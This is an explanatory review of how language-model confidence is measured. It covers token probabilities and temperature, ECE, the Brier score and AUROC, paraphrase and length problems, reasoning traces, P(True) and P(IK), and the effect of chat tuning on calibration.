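# How language-model confidence moved from token probabilities to stated confidence and repeated sampling

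## Calibration and how token probabilities were used to measure it

Confidence estimation for a language model means giving each of its answers a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. Users can then rely on the high-scoring answers and check the others by hand. Until about 2022, researchers mostly took this number from the probabilities a model computes for each word as it writes. Since then, they have often asked the model to state how sure it is, or asked it the same question many times and measured how far the answers agree. Accounts of the change usually give three causes: models began to answer in free prose instead of picking from a list, developers began to tune them for conversation, and companies selling access to the strongest models withheld the probabilities. Researchers need experiments to tell how much of the shift these circumstances forced and how much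 was an improvement in method, and nearly all of those experiments use a few measures borrowed from forecasting and classification.

### Where the probabilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A program then picks the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A 200-token answer therefore comes with 200 probability distributions. Software interfaces that expose the probabilities usually return their logarithms, called logprobs.

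Temperature is a number T that divides every score before the softmax:

p(k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the score of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and at T = 0.5 they sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens. Most users know temperature as a setting that makes a model's output more or less varied, but calibration researchers also use it to correct miscalibrated probabilities.

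Developers usually build a chat assistant in two stages. They first train a network on a very large body of text only to predict the next token, which produces a base model. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, or chat tuning, with example replies, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that people prefer.

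Training a model to predict the next token gives some reason to take its probabilities seriously. The training loss, negative log-likelihood, is higher the less probability the model gave to the token that came next. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) cites the standard result that the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The rewards used in chat tuning are not guaranteed to have this property.

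### Scoring a confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers with a confidence of 70%, 70% are correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition as P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1. Nobody can check that for every possible p with a finite set of answers, so researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by group size:

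ECE = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

Suppose a model answers twenty questions, ten with a confidence of 0.9 and ten with a confidence of 0.6. Seven answers in the first group are correct, and six in the second. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

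The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, computed without grouping the answers. The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 0.9 confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.6, it is 0.16 and 0.36. The squared differences for the twenty answers add up to 0.07 + 2.43 + 0.96 + 1.44 = 4.90, and dividing by twenty gives 0.245. Lower is better for both measures.

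Neither number isolates discrimination, which is how well the confidences separate correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The example has 13 correct and 7 wrong answers, which make 91 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 28 pairs, the same confidence in 45 and the lower confidence in 18, so the AUROC is 0.555, barely better than chance.

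Suppose the same model gives all twenty answers a confidence of 0.65, its overall accuracy. The answers form one group with an accuracy of 0.65, so the ECE is zero. But correct and incorrect answers all have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the confidences don't help a user decide which answers to check. A third version keeps the original two groups but lowers the first group's confidence from 0.9 to 0.7, its accuracy.

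| Confidence attached to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 for everything | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, but the corrected version has a slightly better Brier score. The difference is small because the two groups differ so little in accuracy. The uninformative constant also has a better Brier score than the original, whose overconfidence raised its score more than its weak discrimination lowered it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster can minimise it only by giving the true probabilities, whereas predicting the average accuracy can push ECE towards zero.

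Real models can come close to the constant forecaster. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn that a model's confidences can bunch into a narrow range, and that ECE is deceptively low if that range lies near the model's average accuracy. They therefore print a calibration plot, which charts accuracy against confidence for each group of answers, next to every ECE. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Guo and colleagues used 15 confidence intervals of equal width, while other work uses 10, or groups with equal numbers of answers, so small differences between ECE figures from different papers mean little.

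The standard correction is temperature scaling. A researcher takes a set of questions with known answers, finds the single temperature T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on them, and uses that T for later predictions. This does not change the order of the options, so the chosen answer and the accuracy stay the same. Guo and colleagues tried this on a 110-layer image classifier with 100 categories, and the ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. Müller and colleagues point out that rescaling works only if the scores' ranking of answers is still related to their correctness, because it cannot restore information the scores have lost.

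### Multiple choice, where one token is the whole answer

A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, which may have little to do with whether a statement is true. The two match most closely on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The prompt contains the question and the options, labeled A, B, C and D, and ends with the word "Answer:". The next token should be a letter, which is the entire answer. The researcher reads the probabilities of the four letters, rescales them to add up to 1, takes the largest as the model's choice and uses its probability as the confidence. Only one option is correct, and the model needs to run just once.

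Early results from token probabilities were discouraging. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and compared GPT-3's average confidence in each subject with its accuracy. With no worked examples in the prompt (the zero-shot setting), the two were only weakly related and differed by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues scored the full text of each candidate answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and dividing by the total over all candidates. For UnifiedQA, a 3-billion-parameter model trained further on question-answering data, most confidences were close to 0 or 1, and the ECE was 0.095 on one collection of tests and 0.222 on a harder one. The researchers excluded free-form answers because they found it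 hard to judge which were correct.

Guo and colleagues had found that larger image classifiers were worse calibrated than small ones. Their explanation was that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and can then reduce its loss only by raising its confidence. Jiang and colleagues saw the reverse with language models. The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.067, compared with 0.095 for the 3-billion version. They suggested that large language models were not limited by the amount of training text, whereas image classifiers were limited by a fixed set of labelled images.

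*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested base models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests, and on MMLU and three other sets. A typical prompt asked who the first president of the United States was, listed Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson as (A), (B) and (C), and left the model to supply the label. With questions in this format, the largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. Calibration was also good on LogiQA, a logic test that the models found difficult, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions are somewhat adversarial. Across the BIG Bench tasks, there was no noticeable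 correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was poorer in BIG Bench's default layout, where the options have no letters and the model has to write out the full text of its choice. Kadavath and colleagues argue that the model must see the options before it chooses, because otherwise probability is split between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although they are the same answer.

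Kadavath and colleagues then replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which still leaves a sensible question for the vast majority of MMLU items. Accuracy dropped sharply, and calibration on that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing it, and neither five nor twenty solved examples removed the bias. They ran the test because a model given ordinary options only needs to compare a few concrete answers, and its probabilities can be well calibrated for that without judging whether any one answer is right on its own. A person who asks an open question needs that judgement. They went on to measure it directly by asking the model whether a proposed answer was correct and taking the probability of the token for "true", which they called P(True).

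These 2022 results are for base models, and the paper expected models to be less well calibrated after RLHF. Newer base models are still well calibrated in the lettered format. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports MMLU results for 15 openly available models, with ECE in percentage points. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 0.50 and the 70-billion version 1.16, so the gain from size is hard to see when ECE is this low. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had nearly the same ECE as the 70-billion Llama 3.1, at 1.15, but answered only 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 77% for the larger model.

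The same paper shows that even here, measured calibration depends on which token is read. In many vocabularies "D" and "D with a space in front" are separate tokens, and research groups differ on which one they look up. Switching from the bare letter to the letter with its space cut the ECE of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 7.40 to 1.74, and across models and datasets it changed accuracy by up to 11%. The kind of question also matters, because the probability of the final letter is a worse guide when the answer takes several steps to work out. Müller and colleagues asked models for a bare letter on four multiple-choice sets and found a substantially higher ECE on arithmetic word problems and graduate-level science than on MMLU's factual questions.

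Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability scores but no calibration results. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey, and name the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception.

### Three signals

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC need only a confidence score for each answer and whether the answer was right, so they apply equally to confidence scores that don't come from token probabilities. Work since 2022 mostly compares token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated sampling.

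Token probability is the probability of the token that carries the answer or, for longer answers, some combination of the probabilities of all the tokens. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) multiplies the probabilities of the N tokens in an answer and takes the N-th root, so that long answers do not score low just because they are long. Measuring confidence this way takes one run of the model and requires access to its probabilities.

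Stated confidence is a number or phrase, such as "80%", that a model gives when asked how sure it is. Many papers call it verbalized confidence. Measuring it requires only the text that the model returns.

Sampling-based confidence measures how much a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The simplest measure is answer frequency. If eight of ten samples name George Washington, the confidence in that answer is 0.8. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* already compared this score with the token-based one, using the most frequent answer as the prediction. Answer frequency also needs only the generated text, but the compute required grows with the number of samples, and Müller and colleagues drew ten for each prompt.

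Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that token probabilities are the only one of these signals that a model always computes, even when nobody wants a measure of confidence. They add that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it names the signal.

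## Why free-form answers have no single probability to read off

On a lettered multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is also the model's probability for option B. Most people instead type a question and get back a free-form answer, which can be a sentence or several paragraphs. The model still computes a probability for each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of that exact text, but the user needs the probability that the claim in the text is true.

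### One claim, many wordings

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, trace the gap to something most prediction problems don't have. An image classifier chooses between outputs that exclude each other, so an image in class 17 is not also in class 29. But "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" make the same claim, and a model that splits its probability between them is uncertain only about phrasing. The probability of the claim is a sum:

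P(claim | question) = Σ P(string | question), over every string with that meaning

Their worked example is the question "What is the capital of France?", with three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability of the string | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.9 (with "It's Paris") |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | 0.9 (with "Paris") |
| London | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.33 |

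Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the sum of −p × ln p over the outcomes, so it is zero when one outcome has all the probability. The entropy over the three strings is 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 = 0.94, and over the two meanings it is 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33. Using the most likely string's probability as the confidence would give 0.5, although the model gives Paris a probability of 0.9.

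If one of the answers were "Rome" instead of "It's Paris", the string probabilities would still be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and their entropy would still be 0.94, but the model would be uncertain which of two cities is correct. The string probabilities alone can't distinguish the two cases. That requires comparing what the answers mean, so Kuhn and colleagues' measure, semantic entropy, uses a second model to compare them.

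Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings is possible only for simple claims. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, note that a complex claim has a vast number of paraphrases, which are hard to demarcate. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that they can't compute a Brier score for free-form text, because it would require the total probability of every way of saying the correct answer. They evaluated their measure by AUROC instead, which is workable but does not measure calibration.

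Two experiments show how much different wordings of the same answer affect confidence scores. Kuhn and colleagues tested a score equal to the difference in probability between the two most likely answers, using a 13-billion-parameter model that answered questions about a passage. Its AUROC was 0.54, close to chance. In individual cases, the gap between two paraphrases was often about the same as the gap between two answers that disagreed. Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 samples per question and computed the entropy over strings, expecting it to be low when a model knows the answer. It had some predictive power on trivia. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, it became less predictive as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

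The same problem had already appeared in multiple choice, when researchers scored the text of each option instead of a letter. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". The model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, which leaves little for the rare phrase "whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" when the first option reads "U.S. of A."

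To correct for this, they divided each option's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". This raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, from 61.0% to 66.7%. The ratio can rank the options but does not give the model's confidence in any of them.

*Surface Form Competition* is about choosing an option from a list. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that strings outside the list can't change which option wins if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The confidence can still be wrong when the choice is unaffected. Suppose the options get 0.5 and 0.2 and the remaining 0.3 goes to other strings. If those strings are all synonyms of the first option, the choice stays the same, but the probability of the claim is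 0.8 and the reading is 0.5.

Even a perfect sum over paraphrases doesn't measure a model's confidence when a question has several correct answers. One of the arithmetic tasks from Lin and colleagues asks for any prime number below 208. There are 46, so a model that chose evenly among them would give each correct answer a probability of only about 0.02. Grouping answers by meaning would not combine these probabilities, because "7" and "13" are different claims.

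### Length, and words that carry no information

The probability of a string is the product of its token probabilities, which are generally below 1, so it shrinks as the string grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.12. The longer answer may make the same claim in more polite wording, so its lower probability doesn't necessarily mean the model is less confident in the claim.

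The usual correction for length is to take the N-th root of the product, which is equivalent to averaging the log-probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues write that it has had empirical success but "little theoretical justification". They argue that dividing by length amounts to assuming that a long answer is, on average, no more uncertain than a short one. That is sometimes roughly right, but when the task is to match a short reference answer, as in the trivia set TriviaQA, a long answer may well be a sign of doubt. They found that the correction made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are a few words long.

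Holtzman and colleagues say that multiple-choice scores are normally averaged over an answer's tokens because this works better, but their results for the largest GPT-3 are mixed. Averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on the easier half of a set of school science questions. Kadavath and colleagues also averaged over tokens when they used a model's loss on its own answer to predict whether the answer was right. Harder programming problems need longer solutions, so summing the loss would partly have measured program length.

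Averaging creates another problem because it gives every token the same weight. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, give the example "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity". Replacing "proposed" with "introduced" keeps the meaning, while replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" makes the sentence false. Suppose each of the seven words is one token, six of them have a probability of 0.99, and "Einstein" has 0.5. The seventh root of the product is about 0.90, so the score barely reflects the doubt about the name. The score would be the same if "proposed" had the 0.5 instead, although the doubt would then be only about wording. Kuhn and colleagues concede that semantic entropy only partly fixes this, because the probabilities it adds up still include the unimportant words.

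### Answers that follow a reasoning trace

Many current models write out their working before they answer, and the final answer is often short, such as a number, a letter or a name. Even when that answer is a single token, the model computes its probability given everything before it, including the model's own working.

Suppose that a model, asked the same question many times, writes working that leads to answer A in 60% of cases and to B in the other 40%. By the time it reaches the final token, the working has settled the matter, and the token gets a probability of 0.99 either way. A user who asks once and gets A sees 0.99. A user who gets B also sees 0.99. The model's overall probability for A is a sum over traces:

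P(A | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(A | question, trace)

This comes to about 0.6, which is 0.6 × 0.99 plus a small amount from the traces that led to B. The full sum has one term for every possible trace. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) approximates it by keeping at most ten tokens of the trace, considering only alternative tokens with a probability above 0.01, and changing one token at a time. This makes the sum feasible but leaves out traces that take a different route from the start. A simpler method is to run the model many times and count how often each answer appears.

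Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured the effect on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They scored each signal by how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. The agreement signal was how often an answer appeared in ten samples. These are their results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images.

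| Version of the model | Accuracy | Ranking by answer probability | Ranking by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Prompted to reason first | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Trained to reason first | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

Reasoning before answering improved the answers but made their token probabilities nearly useless for telling which were right. The proposed cause is implicit answer conditioning, in which the reasoning trace commits the model to a conclusion before it writes the answer, so the token probability reflects agreement with the trace. The test used 3,900 cases from visual questions that require outside knowledge, all with the final answer already in the trace. Masking each appearance of the answer in the trace and recomputing the answer's probability raised the ranking score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for answers without reasoning.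 Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Longer traces went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the inflation.

The pattern has exceptions. On a pet-breed classification task, reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, and the agreement signal also fell, from 0.525 to 0.264 with prompted reasoning. On a set of expert-level questions, the token signal of the model trained to reason fell only a little, from 0.450 to 0.357. All of these models take images as input and can settle on one reading of an ambiguous image while reasoning, so the effect may differ in size in text-only models.

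Another approach scores the tokens of the trace itself. One popular method averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, scores each trace by its lowest window average, and discards the lowest-scoring traces. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this method on 16 traces from a small open model for each of 500 mathematics problems. The score mostly measured the length of the trace. Ranking traces by length alone did as well or better, and once length was accounted for, the score held no information about correctness. Length is again the problem, though the test was narrow, covering only mathematics and one small model.

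0.6 may not always be the right target either. *CALIBER* (2026) separates the confidence a model should have before it reasons, which depends on how likely it is to solve the problem, from the confidence it should have afterwards, which depends on how likely this particular answer is to be correct given the working. In the example, 0.6 is a reasonable estimate for someone who has seen only the question. Someone who has also read the working should move away from 0.6 if they find a mistake or a convincing proof. The 0.99 doesn't reflect that evidence, since it would be the same whether the working was good or bad.

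Using a model's share of answers as a confidence also assumes that the model gives a claim as much probability as the claim deserves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why base models might do this when they answer in a word or a sentence, but the theory does not predict it for answers that follow a chain of reasoning.

### Turning the answer into a true/false question

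The first fix still used token probabilities. Researchers put the model's answer into a new prompt and measured how likely the model was to call it true, rather than how likely it was to write that answer. In May 2022, Lin and colleagues did a version of this by appending "True/false:" to GPT-3's answer and training the model so that the probability of the token "True" would match how often its answers were right. They called this signal the indirect logit.

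Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues did it without further training. Their prompt repeats the question, adds a line such as "Proposed Answer: George Washington was the first president.", asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and ends where the label should come. P(True) is the probability of "(A)", one of two mutually exclusive labels. The proposed answer is now part of the input, so its length and wording no longer lower its score directly. A question with 46 correct answers is not a problem either, because the model judges one at a time.

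"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first tried the true/false format on answers that people had written, pairing the correct option of each BIG Bench question with a random wrong one. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It had more trouble judging its own answers, which were tested on trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word, grade-school mathematics and programming. Without examples from the task, P(True), the probability the model gave to its answer being true, was poorly calibrated and typically sat near 50%. On arithmetic, almost every answer scored above 0.5, right or wrong. The scores still separated good answers from bad ones noticeably, so they ranked the answers reasonably well even though the probabilities were wrong. Twenty solved examples from the same task improved the calibration but did much less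 for the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

A model has trouble judging its own answers partly because its wrong answers were plausible enough for it to generate. Models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

Kadavath and colleagues drew five answers to a question from the model, listed them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and then asked it to judge one of them. In their example, the question is who the third president was, and the model has to judge the answer James Monroe after seeing a list with Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each. Showing the model its own answers improved results significantly on the short-answer tasks and less on mathematics and code. They compared this to methods that measure agreement between samples, except that here the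 model sees the samples instead of a program counting them.

How well P(True) works depends on the model. When Kuhn and colleagues tried it on the openly available OPT models, it was much worse than semantic entropy at predicting which trivia answers were right. Their largest model had 30 billion parameters and their prompt had ten examples, compared with 52 billion and twenty in the original work. Kadavath and colleagues had found that self-evaluation improves with model size, so the comparison is weak evidence of how P(True) would do on a stronger model. Welch and colleagues included a similar yes/no question in their vision-language experiments, with mixed results when models reasoned first. On MathVista, its ranking score rose from 0.473 to 0.557 when they prompted the model to reason, but fell to 0.291 in the version trained to reason.

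### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also had a model estimate the probability that it would answer a given question correctly, without seeing a proposed answer. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". They added a small output layer that produces one number at the end of the question, and trained the whole model to make that number match how often it answered correctly.

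For each question, the model wrote 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The target was therefore the share of correct answers, regardless of their wording or, for mathematics problems, the working that came first. In effect, training taught the model to estimate in one run a success rate measured over 30. The labels depended on whether the answers were correct, not on their string probabilities.

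The 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on held-out trivia questions but much less reliable on other kinds of question. The table gives AUROC and Brier score for a model trained to predict P(IK) on trivia alone and for one trained on all the tasks except GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics set.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on everything except GSM8K |
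|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing word | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

Arithmetic is the clearest case of ranking that transfers without calibration. The trivia-trained model separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't almost as well as the other model did, but its Brier score was more than four times as high. On the missing-word task, it gave low confidence to nearly every answer, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The GSM8K Brier scores are misleadingly good because the model failed most of those problems, so low confidence usually scored well.

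There is some evidence that P(IK) responds to the information available to the model. P(IK) was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. It is less clear whether P(IK) reflects the model's own knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only the second could. The second model's average was 0.477 on the questions only it could answer and 0.409 on those only the first could. Each model therefore predicts its own successes a little better, by about six percentage points, but much of the rest of what P(IK) captures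 may be general difficulty.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* also tried training the model to reply to "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage. The hope was that this method would carry over better to new tasks when the prompt included examples, but early experiments showed no major gains, so the paper used the extra output layer instead.

### Who made the argument, and when

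Researchers objected to string probabilities before access to them was restricted. In April 2021, Holtzman and colleagues, using GPT-3 through OpenAI's beta interface, described how different wordings of an answer compete for probability, which they treated as a problem for choosing answers. Lin and colleagues made this an argument about confidence in May 2022, writing that GPT-3's log-probabilities represent uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim and not over the claim itself. They had access to those log-probabilities and used them as one of their baselines. In July 2022, Kadavath and colleagues, who worked for the company that had trained the models they studied, gave the paraphrase problem as a reason for showing models lettered options. Kuhn and colleagues, in February 2023, used open models that anyone could download.

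The researchers who made this argument all had access to token probabilities, and most kept using them. P(True) is a token probability, and the 2023 form of semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings. The argument is only against reading an answer's own probability as the chance that it is correct. Researchers with access to token probabilities could still use P(True) instead of stated confidence or repeated sampling. Lin and colleagues had another reason for preferring confidence stated in words. Some systems, such as models that look things up in outside sources, have no output probability that anyone can compute, but they can still state a confidence in words.

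## What chat tuning does to token probabilities

Asking a model whether its own answer is true avoids the problem of wording. But P(True) is itself a token probability, and hardly anyone outside research uses a base model, so it is useful in practice only if token probabilities stay informative after chat tuning. Experiments show that chat tuning harms them less than is usually claimed. Tuned models are overconfident, often by 20 percentage points or more. On multiple-choice questions, though, their probabilities still carry much of the information about which answers are right, and dividing a model's scores by one well-chosen number restores most of the calibration.

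### Why rewards push probabilities towards 1

Suppose that a question comes up many times in the training text, and that answer A follows it 60% of the time and answer B the other 40%. A model that gives A a probability of p has an average next-token loss of

−0.6 × ln p − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

The loss is 1.23 at p = 0.95, 0.696 at p = 0.7 and 0.673 at p = 0.6, where it is lowest. Training therefore pulls the probability towards the share of the time that people actually wrote A. (That share need not match the truth, which is one reason to expect trouble on questions about popular misconceptions.)

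Preference training scores whole replies. Suppose reply A earns an average reward of 0.6 and reply B earns 0.4, and the model answers A with probability p and B otherwise. The expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, so it is highest when the model always answers A, even if 40% of people prefer B. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which keeps p below 1, but the reward does not push p toward 0.6, the share of people who prefer A.

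Supervised chat tuning trains the model on example replies with the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the optimum is still for token probabilities to match the true frequencies. Two other methods have a different optimum. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model with a reward, and direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one.

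### The first before-and-after comparisons

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which plotted calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after chat tuning. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the tuned model was clearly less well calibrated.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) then repeated the comparison in *Just Ask for Calibration* using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was openly available as both a base and a chat model. They used trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Chat tuning generally made the expected calibration error (ECE) worse. It also generally lowered the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident answers. This area depends on both how well confidence ranks the answers and how many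 of them are right.

Their paper describes these scores as log-probabilities, but they are answer frequencies over ten samples, because many tuned models came without token probabilities. This often-cited result is therefore better evidence about repeated sampling than about the probability of any one token. The two are connected, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will give that answer nearly every time. The paper mainly tested stated confidence as a replacement for these scores, and stated confidence was often better calibrated.

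*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 was significantly better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. Because GPT-3.5 is an older and weaker model, this comparison leaves open whether GPT-4 was better or worse calibrated than it had been before tuning.

### Calibration as the absence of easy improvements

The loss argument above covers a single token with two possible values. It is less obvious why a model that learns one token at a time should be calibrated about the meaning of a whole sentence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, proposes an explanation. The paper measures a model's confidence in an answer as the share of its sampled answers that have the same meaning.

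Suppose that when a base model's largest group of answers holds 70% of the probability, that group is correct only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every answer in such a group by 0.643, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. The group's share would become 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.60. If this correction is easy to learn, a thoroughly trained model should already make it, because training adjusts the model to lower its loss.

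The argument has three steps, and only one has a complete proof.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated over groups of answers exactly when no rule of this kind lowers its loss | Proved |
| A base model has no easily learned improvement left | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker statement |
| The rule is easy to learn if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it writes one | Partly proved |

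The researchers prove the equivalence in the top row for any model, any way of grouping answers and any set of questions. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if it can gain very little from such rules.

The assumption about base models is plausible because it only requires training to find easy improvements, not the best possible model. An earlier theorem partly supports it by showing that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks produces a model that none of those adjustments would improve.

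The last step accounts for the model writing one token at a time. To make a Paris-type answer less likely overall, the model has to change the probability of the first token, before any answer exists. To do that, it needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris. The Apple researchers prove that a small circuit could apply the rule, given the model's original token probabilities and running estimates of this kind, but they don't prove that training will find the rule.

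The condition requires the model to predict its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. It should hold for "What is the capital of France?" and fail for a long mathematics problem, where the model can't know its result before doing the working. The theory therefore covers only base models that answer directly, though models that reason first, or that developers have trained on rewards or preferences, may still be calibrated. It also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text, and the researchers would not be surprised if it failed on TruthfulQA.

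The same reasoning may explain the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues described in 2017. People who train language models stop before the loss on held-out text rises, but those who train classifiers care about the error rate and often continue while the loss on held-out images gets worse. This can leave them with a model that a simple correction would improve.

### What tuning did in the tests

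The Apple researchers ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each question they drew 50 answers at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made no noticeable difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well. (Kadavath and colleagues saw calibration improve with size, but they measured the probabilities of option letters.) Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

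The closest study of the cause compared three versions of Mistral 7B, which were the base model, the same model after supervised tuning, and the supervised version after DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better. The loss argument predicts this result, since only DPO abandons the next-token loss. However, the study covers a single lineage of a small model and uses answer frequency as its measure.

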